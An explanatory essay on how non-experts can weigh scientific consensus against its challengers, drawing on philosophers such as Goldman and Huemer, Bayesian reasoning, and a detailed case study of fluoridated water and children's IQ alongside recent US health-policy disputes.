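The record of a particular field is more useful than that of science as a whole because the field's claims rely on similar methods and have similar weaknesses. We can learn much more about whether a drug works from the failure of earlier drugs with the same kind of evidence than from the failure of the ether theory, which is almost irrelevant. Even a single field can be too broad a group. In cardiology guidelines, for example, recommendations based on several randomised trials lasted better than those based on expert opinion.

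Reversals are also ambiguous evidence, because each one shows both that experts made an error and that somebody was able to find it. Suppose two fields each have 100 accepted claims, of which 20 are false. One field tests its claims thoroughly and rejects 15 of the false ones, leaving 5 errors among 85 claims, or 6%. The other rejects only 2, so it has had fewer reversals but is now less reliable, with 18 errors among 98 claims, or 18%.

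But many reversals can also be a sign of an unreliable field. If a third field starts with 60 false claims and rejects 15, more than half of its remaining claims are false. To tell a reliable field from an unreliable one, we need to know how thoroughly researchers test their claims and how many survive. A lack of reversals is reassuring only if people have seriously looked for errors, and for decades hardly anyone did so for claims about low levels of lead.

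How researchers found an error also matters, because it can show which other claims may share the same weakness. After the hormone trial, doctors had good reason to be more suspicious of other benefits seen only in cohort studies of people who chose a treatment. They still had little reason to doubt that antibiotics cure ulcers, because randomised trials had already tested that.

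## How a non-expert should weigh a consensus against its challengers

Most people who have to decide whether to believe the experts can't check the evidence themselves. A councillor voting on whether to put fluoride in the town's water doesn't have years to learn epidemiology, and a skilled challenger can make a weak case sound strong. But challengers are sometimes right, as Barry Marshall was when he argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Outsiders need a way to judge a dispute without settling the science themselves.

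### The Galileo gambit

When experts reject their ideas, people often compare themselves to Galileo, whom the Catholic Church convicted in 1633 for teaching that the Earth moves around the Sun. Their argument, which critics call the Galileo gambit, is that the authorities rejected Galileo and he was right, so the experts rejecting them are probably wrong too. It fails because experts also reject a great many wrong ideas. Galileo's case rested on evidence that other people could check, such as the moons that anyone with a decent telescope could see circling Jupiter.

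The gambit seems stronger than it is because people remember the challengers who were right. Marshall won a Nobel Prize, while hardly anyone has heard of Fenton Turck or Edward Rosenow, who also blamed bacteria for ulcers but identified the wrong ones.

Suppose that 1 in 100 people who challenge a well-supported consensus is right, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. One of them then produces a result that is 20 times more likely if the challenge is right than if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%, so the challenger is still probably wrong despite the impressive result.

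The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody has measured. If 1 in 10 such challengers were right, the same result would raise the chance to 69%, but if only 1 in 1,000 were, it would raise it to 2%. A second result of the same strength would raise the original 17% to 80%, but only if it came from a study that didn't share the first one's flaws. A 17% chance is easily high enough to justify a proper trial when the disease is common and the treatment is cheap.

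One way to choose a starting figure is to ask what the new idea contradicts. Science-Based Medicine quotes a reader who points out that an idea is implausible if it conflicts with earlier data, but not just because it conflicts with earlier explanations. Treating ulcers with antibiotics conflicted with the acid theory, but not with the observation that lowering acid heals ulcers. Homeopathy would require much of chemistry to be wrong. This test can't identify every mistaken challenger, and it wouldn't have settled the case of John Lykoudis, who was probably right about ulcers but had the same sort of evidence as a quack.

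### Judging experts instead of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could give a novice good reason to trust one expert over another: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and other experts' ratings, signs of bias, and track records.

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to judge because the important steps usually depend on facts that only specialists can assess. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, but warns against relying on the speed and smoothness of replies, since coaching can produce both.

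Counting experts is less useful than it looks. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so that an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. A second expert who copies the first adds nothing, even if they copy only 40% of the time, as long as copying is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. An independent expert of the same quality would raise the ratio to 16. An expert who reads the first expert's reasoning critically, and accepts 90% of the correct conclusions but only 45% of the mistaken ones, would raise it to 8.

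The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often learn from the same few colleagues. But he accepts that scientists have reason to criticise one another, so near-unanimity among them is usually significant evidence. A 60–40 split is much weaker evidence for a novice, because the smaller group might be more reliable or more independent.

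Bias is often easier to detect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs that already looked promising, but the gap is a good reason to check who paid. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect.

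Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a non-expert's best evidence about whom to trust. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. But non-experts can never check many disputed health claims this way, such as the claim that eggs slightly raise the risk of heart disease.

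*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects that looking for such clues won't reliably lead people to better-justified judgements. A well-funded campaign can supply credentials, confident speakers and a long list of signatures. Goldman's clues probably work better for dismissing a weak challenger than for choosing between two serious ones.

### The case for deferring

Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that people who want true beliefs usually shouldn't assess the evidence on public controversies themselves. Nobody would choose an instrument that is right 60% of the time over one that is right 80% of the time, even if the less reliable one were their own eyes. An ordinary person who studies a question will usually be less reliable than people who have spent their careers on it. So when experts agree, Huemer recommends believing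 them. When they disagree, he recommends that amateurs suspend judgement, because even the experts' methods can't settle the question.

Huemer argues that even if non-experts look at the evidence as well as consulting the experts, they should give their own impressions very little weight next to those of many specialists. He adds that people tend to overrate their own impressions. He makes an exception when there is good reason to think that bias has kept the experts from looking at the evidence properly and that ordinary people are less biased. The mere possibility that experts are biased isn't enough, because amateurs might be biased too. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* also argues that people should typically defer without using their own reasons about the subject.

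Huemer's advice is right for most technical questions, but it assumes that people already know who the experts are and whether they agree. Finding that out takes some critical thinking, and an industry or a campaign may be trying to confuse the public. Suspending judgement also isn't always possible. In 1965, childcare books disagreed about which position babies should sleep in, but parents still had to choose one.

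### When amateurs should trust themselves

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is more willing to disagree with experts. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues that people should look at what experts gain by being right. Anyone who spots a mistake in the price of a major company's shares can make a fortune by correcting it, so an amateur who thinks they have found one is almost certainly wrong. But nobody at a central bank gets a bonus when the economy improves, and no outsider can profit by fixing the bank's policy, so a mistake there could last for years.

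Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. He wrote that the economy had been shrinking and then grew by 2.3% after the bank changed course in 2013. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that Japan's economy had not been shrinking before 2013, except during the global recession, and that its growth did not clearly change afterwards. Barnett doesn't claim the new policy was wrong. But if Yudkowsky could misread the result of his own best test while trying to show that he can know better than the experts, other amateurs should be careful too.

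His other example is stronger. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that a small lightbox hadn't helped, so he put up 130 bright LED bulbs at a cost of about $600. He found no published study of the idea. Her symptoms mostly went away the first winter and partly the second. One patient without a comparison group proves little, but the bulbs were cheap and easy to remove, so he didn't need to be confident that they would work. A cheap, safe experiment requires much less evidence than telling other people that their doctors are wrong.

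Incentives help explain some errors in medicine and environmental health, including those about ulcers and lead. Poor incentives make an error more likely to last, but they don't show that an error exists or that a particular critic has found it.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains why a convincing argument may be weak evidence for its conclusion. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him completely persuasive. Then he found the rebuttals persuasive, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks finally helped. Their theories were just as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field and should believe the professors.

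If false theories sound as convincing to a reader as true ones, then how convincing a theory sounds has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule and gives that reader no evidence about whether it is true. This depends on the subject as well as the reader, so someone can be a poor judge of ancient history and a good judge of plumbing. Readers can test their judgment on a subject by reading several incompatible challengers, not just the most famous one, and seeing whether more than one sounds convincing. Alexander also admits that if everyone ignored surprising arguments, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong. Specialists and people willing to spend years on a question can examine those arguments, while everyone else can wait for their results.

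### Questions to ask

These arguments and the history of reversals suggest five questions that an outsider can often answer:

1. What kind of study supports the consensus, and do studies with different weaknesses agree?
2. How independent are the sources?
3. Who paid, and could anyone else have afforded to look for an error?
4. Is it a finding or a piece of advice?
5. Do the critics make predictions that could prove them wrong, as Marshall did about ulcer relapses?

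The last question applies to defenders of the consensus too.

### Fluoride and children's IQ

Many US towns add fluoride to tap water to prevent tooth decay. Since 2015, the federal government has recommended a level of 0.7 milligrams per litre (mg/L). Opponents say the added fluoride lowers children's intelligence.

In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, concluded with moderate confidence that children exposed to more fluoride than they would get from water at 1.5 mg/L tend to have lower IQs. It found too little evidence to tell whether 0.7 mg/L has any effect. Its scientists, led by Kyla Taylor, published a meta-analysis of 74 studies in January 2025. None of the studies came from the United States, and the team rated 52 as having a high risk of bias. Overall, children with higher exposure had lower IQs, but the team found no such association when it looked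 only at water with less than 1.5 mg/L.

The evidence of harm mostly concerns fluoride levels at least twice as high as those in fluoridated water. Nearly all of it is observational, and places with a lot of natural fluoride may differ from others in poverty, schooling or other contaminants. The reviewers did not show whether 0.7 mg/L is harmful or safe.

The court rulings on fluoridation are weaker evidence of harm than the headlines imply. Opponents asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban fluoridation in 2016 and sued when it refused. In September 2024 the federal judge Edward Chen ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L poses an "unreasonable risk", a legal standard that doesn't require certainty that anyone is being harmed. The EPA appealed, and the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, threw out the ruling in May 2026.

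The American Dental Association's *Court of Appeals Rules EPA Case 'Commandeered' by Lower Court* (2026) applauded the decision, but the decision was about procedure. Courthouse News reports that the appeals judges faulted Chen for pausing the case to wait for a study that both sides had agreed not to use at trial. The judges didn't decide whether 0.7 mg/L is an unreasonable risk, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* points out. According to E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*, the case returns to Chen without the toxicology programme's final report or other recent studies, and the opponents' lawyer says Chen must now decide it on the evidence as it stood in August 2020. His ruling will therefore be a poor guide to the current science.

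It helps to ask whether a challenger's sources are independent. An opponent of fluoridation could cite a federal report, a meta-analysis in a leading journal and a judge's ruling, but these amount to roughly one source. The same programme produced the report and the meta-analysis, and the report supplied much of the evidence for the ruling.

Newer American studies are more relevant because they cover ordinary exposure, but their results conflict. *Tracking 10,317 members of Wisconsin's high school class of 1957* (Brown, 2026) describes a study that found no link between fluoridated water in childhood and IQ at 16, or thinking skills up to age 80, after adjusting for family background. HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy* reports on more than 2,500 US children. Those whose mothers had more fluoride from public water during pregnancy scored lower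 on fluid cognition (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems), particularly if they were under seven.

Both results may be right. People who finished high school in 1957 were mostly born around 1939, and no US city added fluoride to its water until 1945. Unless their water contained natural fluoride, they weren't exposed in the womb or as babies, when opponents think the risk is greatest. So the Wisconsin study is decent evidence about later childhood but weak evidence about pregnancy. The pregnancy study has problems too. Towns that fluoridate differ in other ways from towns that don't, and the association it found, which is strongest in the youngest children, could reflect a delay they outgrow, or chance.

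In a 2025 study that partly fills the gap, the sociologist John Robert Warren and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that Americans who were in high school in 1980 did slightly better on school tests if they came from places with recommended fluoride levels. Many of these students would have been exposed from conception, but the team had to infer where they had grown up from where they went to school.

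Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Dental organisations have promoted fluoridation for decades and would be embarrassed to be wrong, though they don't obviously make money from preventing decay. The groups that sued asked for $9.5 million in legal fees after Chen's ruling, according to Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. et al v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Neither fact is a reason to distrust the measurements. The pregnancy study had funding from the National Institutes of Health, which has no product to sell.

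Whether to fluoridate is a separate question from whether fluoride affects IQ. A 2024 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, estimated that starting fluoridation now spares the average child about a quarter of a decayed, missing or filled baby tooth, and that the true benefit could be zero. The benefit was much larger before fluoride toothpaste became common. If it is now that small, a town could reasonably stop fluoridating because of a modest chance of harm, or continue because poor children who rarely see a dentist benefit most. Neither decision would show that scientists had changed their minds about IQ.

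Both sides of the fluoridation debate can make predictions. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025. If fluoride at 0.7 mg/L lowers IQ, children conceived in those states after the bans should eventually score higher relative to children in similar states that kept fluoridation. If fluoridation still protects teeth, they should also have more tooth decay. The IQ effect would be hard to detect. Even without confounding, researchers would need about 3,500 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference.

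For now, an outsider has good reason to think high levels of fluoride may be harmful, but little reason to think 0.7 mg/L does much damage to children who drink it. The effects of exposure before birth are less certain. Low-fluoride water costs little, so a worried pregnant woman could drink it, just as Yudkowsky could try the light bulbs.

### Challengers in public office

Some critics of medical consensus now run the agencies that issue official advice. Marty Makary, who became head of the FDA in 2025, argued in his 2024 book *Blind Spots* that groupthink leads doctors into harmful mistakes, citing the peanut and hormone cases. Vinay Prasad, who worked on several of the studies that counted medical reversals, took charge of the FDA's vaccine division in May 2025.

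That month, the two argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that companies should run new randomised trials before the FDA approved further COVID-19 boosters for healthy people under 65, instead of relying on antibody levels. This is a reasonable lesson to draw from past reversals, since antibody levels are a surrogate measure, and doctors have drawn wrong conclusions from surrogates before. Critics replied that the virus changes so fast that a trial's results could be out of date by the time they arrived. The two sides disagree about the harm of waiting, and past reversals don't provide the evidence to resolve that.

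An official who demands trials should do so consistently. That standard should have ruled out the exaggerated claim about hormones and the heart that Makary's agency and its parent department promoted in November 2025.

Kalichman (2026), in *Denialism as health policy*, makes a similar complaint about the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom he calls a denialist. At his confirmation hearings, Kennedy cited a study of 47,000 nine-year-olds in Florida that claimed to link vaccines to autism, and said he just wanted to "follow the science". Kalichman replies that critics had found major problems with the study's methods and that Kennedy ignored the many studies that found no link. Children who see doctors often are also more likely to be vaccinated and to receive a diagnosis, which could by itself create an association. Someone who rejects a consensus because observational studies can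 mislead shouldn't replace it with one weak observational study.

Kennedy's department also ended or cut back 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, saying the vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections like COVID-19 and flu. This is partly true, because protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months. But in large randomised trials in 2020, two such vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases at first, and protection against severe illness lasted longer. The famous reversals on hormones and peanuts happened because trials contradicted weaker evidence, so they are a poor precedent for disregarding trials.

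Fluoride is also under official review. Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride* reprints the EPA's announcement of a protocol for a new assessment, which the agency links to the administration's "Make America Healthy Again" campaign. Kennedy had called for an end to fluoridation before he took office, so people have reason to wonder whether the result is already decided. Publishing the methods first is a safeguard because outsiders can check whether the agency followed them.

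When challengers hold office, official advice becomes a less reliable guide to what specialists think. Readers can compare that advice with any report from the government's own scientific advisers. Someone who read only the 2026 advice on full-fat dairy, for example, could have mistaken a change in government policy for a change in scientific opinion.
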